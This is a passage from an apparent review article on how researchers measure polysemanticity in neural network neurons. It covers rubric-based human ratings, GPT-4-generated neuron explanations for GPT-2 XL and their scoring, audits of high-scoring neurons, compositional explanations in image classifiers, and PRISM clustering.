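Weak activations are noisy even for learned features. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens that activate the Arabic feature above a level of 5, but only 25% of those that barely activate it. A test over the full range is therefore hard to pass, because a neuron can fail it through either weak noise or a second meaning.

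*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more orderly pattern in larger language models, where different topics tend to fall in different parts of a unit's activation range. For one unit in Llama-3.2-3B, news items near the middle of the range were about science and technology, while those near the upper end also included business. These units are coordinates of the vectors passed between layers, which Gurnee and colleagues would not call neurons, so the result may not apply to MLP neurons.

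### One rater and a 14-point rubric

Adam Jermyn, a co-author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, scored neurons and learned features blind. The researchers divided the activation range of each neuron or feature, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly from them. Jermyn formed one interpretation from the whole range and then scored intervals against it. He scored 412 intervals across 162 neurons and features.

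| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well it fits the output tokens that the neuron or feature makes more likely | 0–3 |
| If some output tokens don't fit, whether their effect sizes are clearly separate from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because when the output tokens get full marks, there are no misfits to earn the one-point item. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered features with scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they call that threshold very subjective.

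The rubric does not count how many meanings a neuron has. A rater who interpreted neuron 489 as responding to "text that is not in English" might give it 3 points for confidence, 4 for its activations, 2 for its output tokens and 1 for specificity. The total of 10 is a good score, even though the researchers present the neuron as a mixture. Conversely, a neuron with one obvious trigger but no clear effect on the output could get at most 11.

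Equal-width intervals also affect which examples a rater sees. Suppose the number of activations halves from each interval to the next. The lowest three intervals then contain about 87% of all activations and the upper eight about 13%, but sampling evenly across intervals would take 73% of the examples from those upper eight. This sample is much better than a list of top examples, but it still favours strong activations.

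*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about a later study of learned features, asks Anthropic to state what fraction of activations each interval contains. EleutherAI, a research group, instead samples from deciles, each containing a tenth of the activations. In the halving example, at least eight of the ten deciles would lie within the lowest three intervals, so a rater would see mostly weak activations. Deciles better reflect how often a neuron responds to something, while equal-width intervals give more weight to strong activations, which have larger effects on this model's output.

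### Automated checks

Jermyn's sample was small, so the researchers also used Anthropic's Claude 2. In a method adapted from OpenAI, Claude read examples from across the activation range of each learned feature or neuron, wrote a description, and used that description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

In another check, Claude used the same description to predict a neuron's effect on the output. It judged whether each of 100 tokens would plausibly come next. Half were random, and half were among those the neuron made most likely. Claude averaged 58% accuracy for neurons and 74% for learned features, compared with 50% for guessing. The median for neurons was 53%, so a minority of neurons with better scores must have raised the average.

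If Claude never accepts a random token and recognises a share s of the promoted ones, its accuracy is

accuracy = (1 + s) / 2

An accuracy of 58% then corresponds to recognising 16% of the promoted tokens, and 74% to recognising 48%. This check cannot determine how many meanings a neuron has. If a neuron has two equally important meanings and the description captures one of them perfectly, the formula gives an accuracy of 75%, slightly above the average for learned features.

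A control experiment by Bricken and colleagues casts more doubt on the activation check. They shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. The features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the real one. Many of them responded to a single token, such as "file", which is easy to describe and predict. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that such scores often don't distinguish trained from random models over a wide range of sizes (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A high score shows that a description predicts activations, but the pattern it describes may be trivial.

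### The rest of the range in vision networks

Weak activations would matter less if they had little effect on what a network does. To measure their effect, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of a ResNet-50 image classifier to zero in turn. For every image in a set of 50,000, they averaged the resulting changes in accuracy and loss to get the neuron's impact, I. They then calculated how much of the total came from the images that activated the neuron most:

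top impact = Σ |I| over the most activating images / Σ |I| over all images

| Most activating images included | First layer | Last block | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 100 has about eight times the impact of an average image, but together those 100 account for only 1.5% of the total impact. The method may partly explain this low share, because setting a neuron to zero removes its usual level of activity as well as its response to a particular image. That could change the output even for images the neuron does not distinguish.

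The other 98.5% of the impact does not necessarily involve other meanings. Oikarinen and Weng show that neuron 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top examples don't include its second meaning. But neuron 140 in the same block responds to different kinds of bird at different activation levels, and they consider it mostly monosemantic.

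Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts fitted to its whole activation range. The formula for neuron 136, for example, begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Formulas for the last block of ResNet-50 contain between four and five concepts on average. Concepts in a formula can share a theme, as these three do, so a neuron may have fewer meanings than its formula has concepts. Formulas for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, contain about two concepts on average. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that this model's neurons tend to be either monosemantic or very hard to interpret, and both kinds have short formulas.

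In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) split each neuron's activations into five ranges and used a program to label each range with a combination of up to three concepts. They then inspected 128 neurons by hand, counting a neuron as polysemantic unless all its labels were related. They judged about 85% to be polysemantic, but warn that these judgements are subjective. An earlier study by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, which used only the highest activations, found 31%.

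Much of that rise could come from checking five ranges instead of one. Even if the lower ranges were no more mixed than the top one, and each range independently had a 31% chance of an unrelated mix of concepts, about 84% of neurons (1 − 0.69⁵) would have at least one such mix. Some of the mixes may be real second meanings, but labelling errors would accumulate in the same way. The lowest range is especially doubtful because, in a ResNet18, 93% of its labels were generic ones such as "black or blue or grey", which the program also gives to untrained networks. A judge who treated these as meanings would class nearly every neuron as polysemantic.

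Crowdsourced ratings have usually covered only the top examples too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that such ratings measure only how many of the strongly activating images fit a description, so "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to dogs. To cover all activation levels, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had people mark which images, drawn from the whole dataset, contained a described concept. The study tested 100 random neurons in each of two networks. Even for the best of five description methods, the average correlation between people's answers and a neuron's activations was only 0.15 to 0.24, depending on the network and on how the researchers combined the answers.

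A single concept therefore describes these neurons poorly over their full activation range. This is expected if the neurons are polysemantic, but yes-or-no answers would also fit a monosemantic neuron imperfectly, because they cannot match the gradations in its activations. Raters also make mistakes, and about 13% of their answers in a pilot were wrong.

### What the median of 0 implies

Scores cannot go below 0, so a median of 0 means that at least half of the neurons Jermyn scored got a 0. If half of the 162 items were neurons and 41 of those 81 scored 0, the 95% interval for the share in the whole layer would run from about 40% to 61%. The true share could be higher still, because the median would also be 0 if many more than half of the neurons had scored 0.

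The neurons that scored 0 are those one rater could not interpret, and some may have scored 0 for reasons other than having several meanings. On random text, the average neuron in this model was active on 46% of tokens, compared with 12% for the average learned feature. A neuron active on nearly half of all text might combine many unrelated meanings, or it might follow one broad statistical pattern that nobody would recognise from a few snippets. A neuron with two obvious meanings might well score above 0, because the rater could form a hypothesis about at least one of them. The polysemantic share could therefore be smaller or larger than the share that scored 0.

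Jermyn also helped to write the rubric, and no second rater checked his scores. Raters can differ widely, and in the SoLU study one rater passed half as many standard neurons as the other two. Blinding reduced the risk of bias, but the neurons were so much more active than the features that he may sometimes have guessed which was which. The researchers also left out about 11% of the learned features because they were never or almost never active. These problems matter less for the comparison with features, where the gap between 0 and 12 is very large, than for an estimate of how common polysemantic neurons are.

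The model is unusually small, with only 512 neurons in its single MLP layer, so it may have to fit more meanings into each neuron than a wider model would. Its results also cannot show how far the 35% from the SoLU study would fall under a full-range test, because the two studies used different models, raters and scoring.

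## Machine-written explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, OpenAI replaced the human rater with a language model. It used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and to score the descriptions. Only about 0.6% of the neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The project covered every neuron, so this figure has no sampling error, but it depends heavily on how well GPT-4 could describe neurons and predict their activations.

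### From excerpts to a score

OpenAI first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). For each neuron, OpenAI then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with the activation next to each one. GPT-4 wrote a short description, such as "days of the week".

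Next, GPT-4 acted as a simulator, using only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some new text, on a scale from 0 to 10. According to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the prediction is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives to each. For example, if it gives 70% to 0 and 30% to 10, the predicted activation is 3.

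The explanation score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are averages, and the sums run over all tokens in ten test excerpts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, because only the relative sizes of the predictions matter.

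For example, suppose the description is "days of the week" and the text is "We meet on Tuesday in Oslo", with one token per word. Neuron A responds mainly to weekdays and more weakly to some other words, while neuron B responds equally to weekdays and cities.

| Token | Predicted | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 8 | 6 |
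| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The predictions average 1, and both neurons average 2. The score for neuron A is 36/√(50 × 30) ≈ 0.93. The score for neuron B is lower, 24/√(48 × 30) ≈ 0.63, because the description does not cover the cities.

A simple approximation helps in reading such scores. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and both its activations and the predicted ones are rare. Precision is the share of tokens fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating tokens that fit the description. Then

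score ≈ √(precision × recall)

A score of 0.8 requires the product of precision and recall to be at least 0.64. If 70% of a neuron's active tokens are weekdays and 30% are cities, a description that mentions only weekdays scores √0.7 ≈ 0.84. The neuron would be among the best explained in the model even though it responds to two unrelated kinds of token.

OpenAI also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as its gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

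ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect description scores 1, and one no better than a constant scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, after finding it a reasonable proxy. OpenAI also confirmed that people preferred descriptions with higher scores.

### How the scores are spread

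OpenAI reported that "over 1,000" neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues counted about 1,700, or 0.6%, in the released data in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). The figures are compatible, but some later papers treat OpenAI's minimum as the actual number. For example, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives approximately 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%.

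Choi and colleagues give OpenAI's average score as 0.151. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) sampled 400 neurons from the release and found an average of 0.160 and a median of 0.099. A few high scores pull the average above the median.

These sources give the share of neurons above three different levels:

| Score | Share of neurons above it | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 50% | the median in Chen's sample |
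| 0.72 | about 1.5% | a comparison reported by Atkinson and Feucht |
| 0.80 | about 0.6% | Huang and colleagues' count |

The first figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. OpenAI released a score for every neuron, so anyone can calculate the share at other cut-offs. No particular cut-off separates neurons with one meaning from the rest.

Lee and colleagues found most of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the early layers, and OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. OpenAI adds that most of the well-explained neurons "are not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell steeply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models, so the 0.6% may not hold for a model of another size, even one with a similar design.

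### Top excerpts and random excerpts

The average score of about 0.15 comes from tests on ten excerpts per neuron, five containing some of the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. OpenAI also scored descriptions on random text alone, which is a harder test but closer to the neuron's usual behaviour. Those scores were generally quite low, and Atkinson and Feucht describe the mixed scores as more encouraging.

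One reason to include top excerpts is that a neuron may activate too rarely to show up in random ones. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens, so a neuron that activates on one token in 1,000 has only a 1 − 0.999³²⁰ ≈ 27% chance of activating anywhere in them. If it never activates, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is undefined.

The other reason is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that works on random text. Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI still wanted to test its method as if researchers had already solved this problem. Top excerpts make that easier because they are more likely to share one meaning. Using them is sensible for developing a method, but it hides part of what a prevalence estimate should measure. Anthropic's later variant hides less because it samples from the full activation range.

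The mix of excerpts also makes moderate scores hard to interpret. Chen tested a rule that does not use the description and simply predicts 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 for every token in the others. This rule had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

The rule has an unfair advantage, because GPT-4 was not told which excerpts were which and Chen devised the rule after seeing the data. But it shows that a score of about 0.2 is possible without any information about which tokens activate a neuron. A vague description such as "text about football" could get a similar score if it helps the simulator recognise the right excerpts.

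The descriptions are still informative. When Chen gave another simulator the descriptions of the wrong neurons, its average score fell from 0.197 to 0.017.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A low score can mean that a neuron is polysemantic or that it encodes a concept people have no word for. It can also come from a poor description of a simple neuron, or from a simulator that misapplies a good description.

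EleutherAI illustrates the problem of poor descriptions with a neuron, found by an OpenAI researcher, that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but low recall. Either description would lower the neuron's score, even though it seems to have one meaning. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad.

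The score alone doesn't show which kind of error caused it. By the approximation above, a score of 0.71 could belong to a neuron with two equally common meanings, only one of which is in the description, or to a neuron with one meaning and a description twice as broad as it should be.

Luck in writing the description can matter just as much. Choi and colleagues show five descriptions that one model wrote for the same neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a newer language model. One, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01. Another listed word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. With only one attempt per neuron, this neuron could have scored near either end of the distribution.

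OpenAI paid contractors to write descriptions of neurons and found that GPT-4's were worse. But *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports that the human descriptions also scored poorly, so most neurons would probably have scored poorly even with a better explainer. This makes polysemanticity a more plausible cause of the low scores but doesn't establish it, because a person also has to summarise a complicated neuron briefly and rely on a simulator to apply the summary.

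### Raising scores without changing the neurons

Lee and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help. OpenAI's prompt put an activation value after every token, which makes the text difficult to follow. Their simplest alternative, called Summary, shows the ordinary text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. They tried both prompts on neurons drawn equally from all 48 layers, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator:

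| Prompt | Average score, GPT-3.5 as explainer | Average score, GPT-4 as explainer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Summary | 0.125 | 0.124 |

The new prompt raised GPT-3.5's scores by 30% but made no significant difference to GPT-4's. A clearer prompt can therefore compensate for a weaker explainer, but prompt format probably doesn't explain why most of OpenAI's scores were low.

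Lee and colleagues also studied neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's release. When they used GPT-4 and the original prompt to describe these neurons again, the average score was only 0.23. Their simulator was weaker, and some of the neurons had probably scored above 0.35 by luck. Five of the researchers also rated GPT-4's descriptions of such neurons against the activations shown on OpenAI's website, and the average rating was 4.4 out of 5. People may judge that a description fits well even when it predicts activations poorly.

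Changing the simulator can affect scores more than changing the prompt. Chen gave GPT-4's original descriptions to Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, and to a version of Llama. Choi and colleagues also scored one set of descriptions with two simulators.

| Neurons and descriptions | Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 in GPT-2 XL, described by GPT-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 |
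| The same | GPT-4 | 0.160 |
| The same | Jev | 0.197 |
| 100 in Llama-3.1-8B, described by Choi and colleagues' explainer | Llama-3.1-70B, using OpenAI's prompting method | 0.38 |
| The same | Llama-3.1-8B, trained to simulate neurons | 0.61 |

Jev's lead over GPT-4 depends on how one measures agreement. Most of the lead came from distinguishing active excerpts from inactive ones, not from picking out the right tokens within an excerpt. When Chen compared only token rankings, Jev was no better than GPT-4. The difference between Llama and GPT-4 is small enough to be due to chance.

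The jump from 0.38 to 0.61 is harder to dismiss, because both scores come from the same neurons and descriptions. Choi and colleagues at the interpretability startup Transluce trained the better simulator on thousands of sets of real activations. They warn that such training could teach a simulator connections between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people. The score of 0.61 may therefore overstate how much a person would learn from the descriptions.

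They also improved the descriptions. For each of Llama's 458,752 neurons, their explainer wrote 25 candidates and kept the one with the highest score. The most common scores in each layer were close to 0.5 or higher, whereas OpenAI's scores clustered near zero in most layers. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, so the steady decline with depth in GPT-2 XL does not occur in every model.

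Some of this improvement comes from changes in the task. Llama's neurons can have negative activations as well as positive ones, and Choi and colleagues described each direction separately. One neuron, for example, has high activations on phrases such as "East coast" and its most negative ones on places around Seattle. Each direction can have a simple description even if the neuron as a whole does not. Their test sets also contained 20 top excerpts and five random ones, while OpenAI used equal numbers of each. The scores therefore can't show that Llama has fewer polysemantic neurons than GPT-2 XL.

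Human descriptions of 100 Llama neurons scored an average of 0.55 with the trained simulator and 0.34 with the other simulator, slightly below the machine-written descriptions in both cases. One of the researchers wrote the human descriptions, spending about 3.6 minutes on each neuron, and could check scores and revise. OpenAI had found that human descriptions scored higher than machine-written ones, so the comparison depends on who writes the human descriptions and what help they get.

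Longer descriptions help too. OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its description based on the neuron's activations on them. *NeuronScope* combines repeated revision with multi-part descriptions and reports higher scores than single-pass methods in three language models. A neuron that scores poorly when described by one short phrase may score well when the description can list its meanings.

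Finally, a neuron's score depends on the excerpts. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, redrew the examples for learned features in two language models. They measured reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

A value of 1 would mean that each feature kept its score. The estimates for simulation scores were −0.02 and −0.05, effectively zero, although the average scores were fairly stable. If neurons behave like these features, an average such as 0.15 could be reproducible even if the list of neurons scoring above 0.8 changed with each draw.

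### An audit of the best-explained neurons

Huang and colleagues examined whether high-scoring descriptions are accurate. They randomly picked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 and treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the description covers and nothing else.

To look for false predictions, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. To look for omissions, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, then had GPT-3.5 decide whether each string fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the mistaken and ambiguous ones.

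The average precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not respond to about a third of the examples that matched their descriptions. The average recall was 0.50, so about half of the strings that activated a neuron did not fit its description. F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions contained a lot of information, though less than their scores suggest. By the earlier approximation, this precision and recall correspond to a score of about 0.57.

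For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The one labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on "1959" but not "2003".

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, whereas OpenAI claimed only that these descriptions covered most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, so low recall doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim. Low recall may reflect faint noise, a description that is too narrow or a second meaning. Neurons with high scores are therefore not necessarily monosemantic.

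The wording of the descriptions adds to the uncertainty. More than 30% of the descriptions in OpenAI's release contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. The answer can change a neuron's precision and recall.

Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a score of 0.95 was no better a sign of accuracy than one of 0.82. The scores may still be informative over their full range. All 300 neurons came from the narrow band between 0.8 and 1, where even a good measure would predict differences in accuracy poorly, and the audit didn't include low-scoring neurons for comparison.

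Huang and colleagues also tested groups of neurons with similar descriptions, using a simple classifier to combine their activations. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer reached 0.69. Almost any moderately large group of neurons seems to carry information about a given concept, whatever the neurons' descriptions.

### How ten excerpts can miss a false prediction

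Huang and colleagues show how an inaccurate description can get a perfect score, using a hypothetical neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, so its precision is 0.5.

The five top excerpts all contain "2000", where the description is right. The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test text. If a share q of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

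1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If q is 0.1%, the test has about a 0.5% chance of detecting the mistake. The real chance is probably somewhat higher, because text that mentions 2000 often mentions 2001 too, so the top excerpts could expose the error. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing test strings from the description, so half of the examples in a case like this would contain "2001".

The same arithmetic applies to a second meaning that activates a neuron less strongly. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to weekdays and half as strongly to card games, which appear in 1% of excerpts. The top excerpts are all about weekdays, and the chance that a card game appears in any of the five random ones is 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%. Otherwise, the explanation "days of the week" can get a perfect score. The 0.6% of neurons above the cut-off may therefore include many polysemantic ones.

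### Swapping a neuron's activations

A neuron could respond to a concept without affecting how the model uses that concept. To test for this, Huang and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, suppose a neuron represents years. If the model runs on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is", it should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

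The researchers used tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, such as converting units and naming capital cities. For each concept, they swapped the activations of the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions. On most tasks, this changed the answers about as often as swapping the activations of the same number of random neurons. Descriptions of number neurons did better than random, but on every task the researchers got much larger effects by choosing neurons whose activations tracked the concept directly.

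In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for about 80% of the layer's effect on the answers. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron was enough. These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to edit a model using OpenAI's descriptions. But they have little bearing on how many neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron with one clear meaning would also fail this test if many others carried the same information.

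### Searching for directions that are easier to describe

OpenAI used directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, to test whether GPT-4 was bad at writing and applying descriptions. If it were, it should do badly on any part of the model. Atkinson and Feucht explain that the procedure starts with a random direction, which GPT-4 describes and simulates in the usual way. A program then adjusts the weights so that the direction's activations match the predictions more closely. GPT-4 writes a new description for the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

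In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4's explanations can therefore score well when a suitable pattern exists, so its limitations alone cannot explain the neurons' low scores.

The comparison favours the directions, because the program chose them to score well and nobody adjusted the neurons. A direction that responds to one common word would score very well, even if the model made little use of it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) avoids part of this problem by using features that a sparse autoencoder learned without any descriptions. It finds them much easier to interpret than neurons, even when all but the most active neurons are set to zero. This suggests weak background activations are not the only reason neurons are hard to describe.

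## Studies that count a neuron's meanings directly

A neuron can lack a good description without having several meanings, so a more direct approach is to list what activates it and judge whether those things belong together. Two studies from 2020 relied on people to do this, one for an image classifier and the other for a language model. Newer methods automate the listing, the judging or both. Of all these, only the image study sorted individual neurons into polysemantic and other kinds, and it classed 31% as polysemantic.

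### Labels that join several concepts

Network Dissection labels each neuron with only its best-matching concept. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the single concept with a formula that can combine several concepts using AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Both methods score how well a label matches a neuron by intersection over union (IoU).

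There are too many formulas to try them all, so the program uses a shortcut called beam search. It first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every other concept, scores the results and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach the limit of ten concepts.

A simple rule determines when adding a concept with OR improves a formula. Suppose the formula and the neuron's active region share I pixels and together cover U. The new concept brings in i more pixels where the neuron is active and e pixels where it is not. The active pixels were already part of the union, so

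new IoU = (I + i) / (U + e)

This is higher than before only if i/e is greater than I/U.

The neuron from the earlier Network Dissection example had 3 active pixels on lamps and 10 on a cat. For "lamp" alone, the IoU is 3/40 = 0.075. Including the cat adds 10 pixels to the intersection and 190 to the union, which lowers the IoU to 13/230 ≈ 0.057, so the search would leave the cat out. If the cat covered 100 pixels instead of 200, the IoU would rise to 13/130 = 0.10, and the label would become "lamp OR cat". A formula can therefore omit a second meaning just because the objects are large.

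Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, using 1,105 concepts. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For example, Network Dissection labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, reached 0.17. This suggests that the neuron responds to sports fields in general.

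Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards combinations that score poorly early in the search. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) give an algorithm that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions on its form. They found that 10–40% of beam-search formulas fell short of the best when concepts overlapped. Overlap is common in these data, since a pixel can belong to a car, a wheel and the colour black. A better formula might add or drop an unrelated concept, so the search method could affect which neurons look polysemantic.

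### Sorting 128 neurons by hand

Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and their formulas:

| Judgement | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One visual theme, with concepts related in meaning, such as kinds of tower | 50 | 39% |
| One visual theme, with concepts that seem unrelated in meaning | 28 | 22% |
| A narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 | 8% |
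| Polysemantic: at least some of the concepts are unrelated | 40 | 31% |

Classifying the 28 neurons in the second row depended on looking at the images. One had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but its images showed that it detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. Someone who read only the formulas would probably have counted all 28 as polysemantic, raising the polysemantic share from 31% to 53%. A judge who looks at the images can also make the opposite mistake, by searching hard enough to find a visual theme that the neuron does not follow.

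The sample gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 40% for the whole layer, assuming every judgement was right. One unrelated concept was enough for a neuron to be counted as polysemantic, and a ten-concept formula has many chances to include one. If each of the nine concepts after the first had a 4% chance of being an error, about 31% of formulas would contain at least one error, even if no neuron were polysemantic.

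Errors that frequent seem unlikely for common concepts. When a formula's IoU is 0.08, adding a concept with OR raises the IoU only if the neuron is active on at least 7.4% of the new pixels, about 15 times its average rate. A concept that appears in only a few images could more easily reach that level by chance.

For one neuron, Mu and Andreas also showed that a second meaning affected the network's output. The neuron contributes to predictions of the scene class "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". The same picture did not have this effect on the other networks they tried, so the mixture of meanings seems to be specific to this one.

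The formulas describe only the top 0.5% of each neuron's activations, which may be one reason 31% is so far below the 85% that La Rosa and colleagues found over the whole range.

### Recurring patterns in text

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studied a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total, and asked people to list every pattern they could find in each neuron's top examples.

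For every sentence in the training data, the study measured each neuron's activation after the first word, the first two words, and so on. It kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. A graduate student in language processing then listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25. A pattern could be shallow, such as the same final word, or semantic, such as a shared topic, and one sentence beginning could fit several patterns. Only one student annotated each neuron.

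The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 per neuron on average. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted at least one pattern.

The average of 3.6 patterns may count related patterns separately, because the annotators did not have to say whether patterns were related. Geva and colleagues print one complete example, neuron 895 in layer 5. Of its 25 sentence beginnings, 21 end in the word "press". Four are about the news media, but three of those also end in "press". The annotator recorded these as two patterns, although they describe largely the same texts.

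Two other beginnings in that example end in "switched", which could be a separate meaning but is one occurrence short of the minimum. A meaning that accounts for 10% of a neuron's strongest activations will appear at least three times among 25 examples only about 46% of the time. The rule can therefore count one meaning twice and miss another.

The count could also include coincidences. Geva and colleagues argue that three random sentences out of 25 would be unlikely to share a pattern. That is true of any particular pattern, but the annotators could choose from a huge number of patterns. Giving them random sentences as a control would have shown how many patterns they find by chance.

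Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked a stricter question about a newer model and got a very different result. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, they sampled 50 neurons from layer 13 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. One researcher read the ten texts that most strongly activated each neuron, mixed with texts for learned features to hide which were which. Eight neurons responded to a concept and six to something superficial, such as a particular word. The other 36, or 72%, had no clear pattern.

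The studies differ in how they judge neurons as well as in which models they examine. If a neuron had four unrelated patterns, each accounting for about a quarter of its top examples, Geva and colleagues' annotators would probably have found all four. Someone looking for one clear pattern in ten texts might see only two or three examples of each and call the neuron uninterpretable. Some of the 36 neurons could be like this, while others may have no recognisable meaning.

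### PRISM's five clusters

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* describes a method that automates both the sorting and the judging. PRISM runs long excerpts of web text through a model, ranks them by a neuron's average activation, and selects 1,000 from the top 1%. A text encoder turns each excerpt into a vector, giving similar texts similar vectors, and k-means clustering divides the vectors into five groups. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then generates a description of each group from its 20 most activating excerpts.

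The encoder also turns the five descriptions into vectors, d₁ to d₅. PRISM's polysemanticity score is their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction:

score = (1/10) × Σ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The sum runs over the ten possible pairs. Despite the score's name, a low value means that a neuron is more polysemantic.

The researchers tested 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL and 60 in Llama 3.1 8B. They treated the score as continuous and set no cut-off, so they didn't report what fraction of the neurons were polysemantic. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

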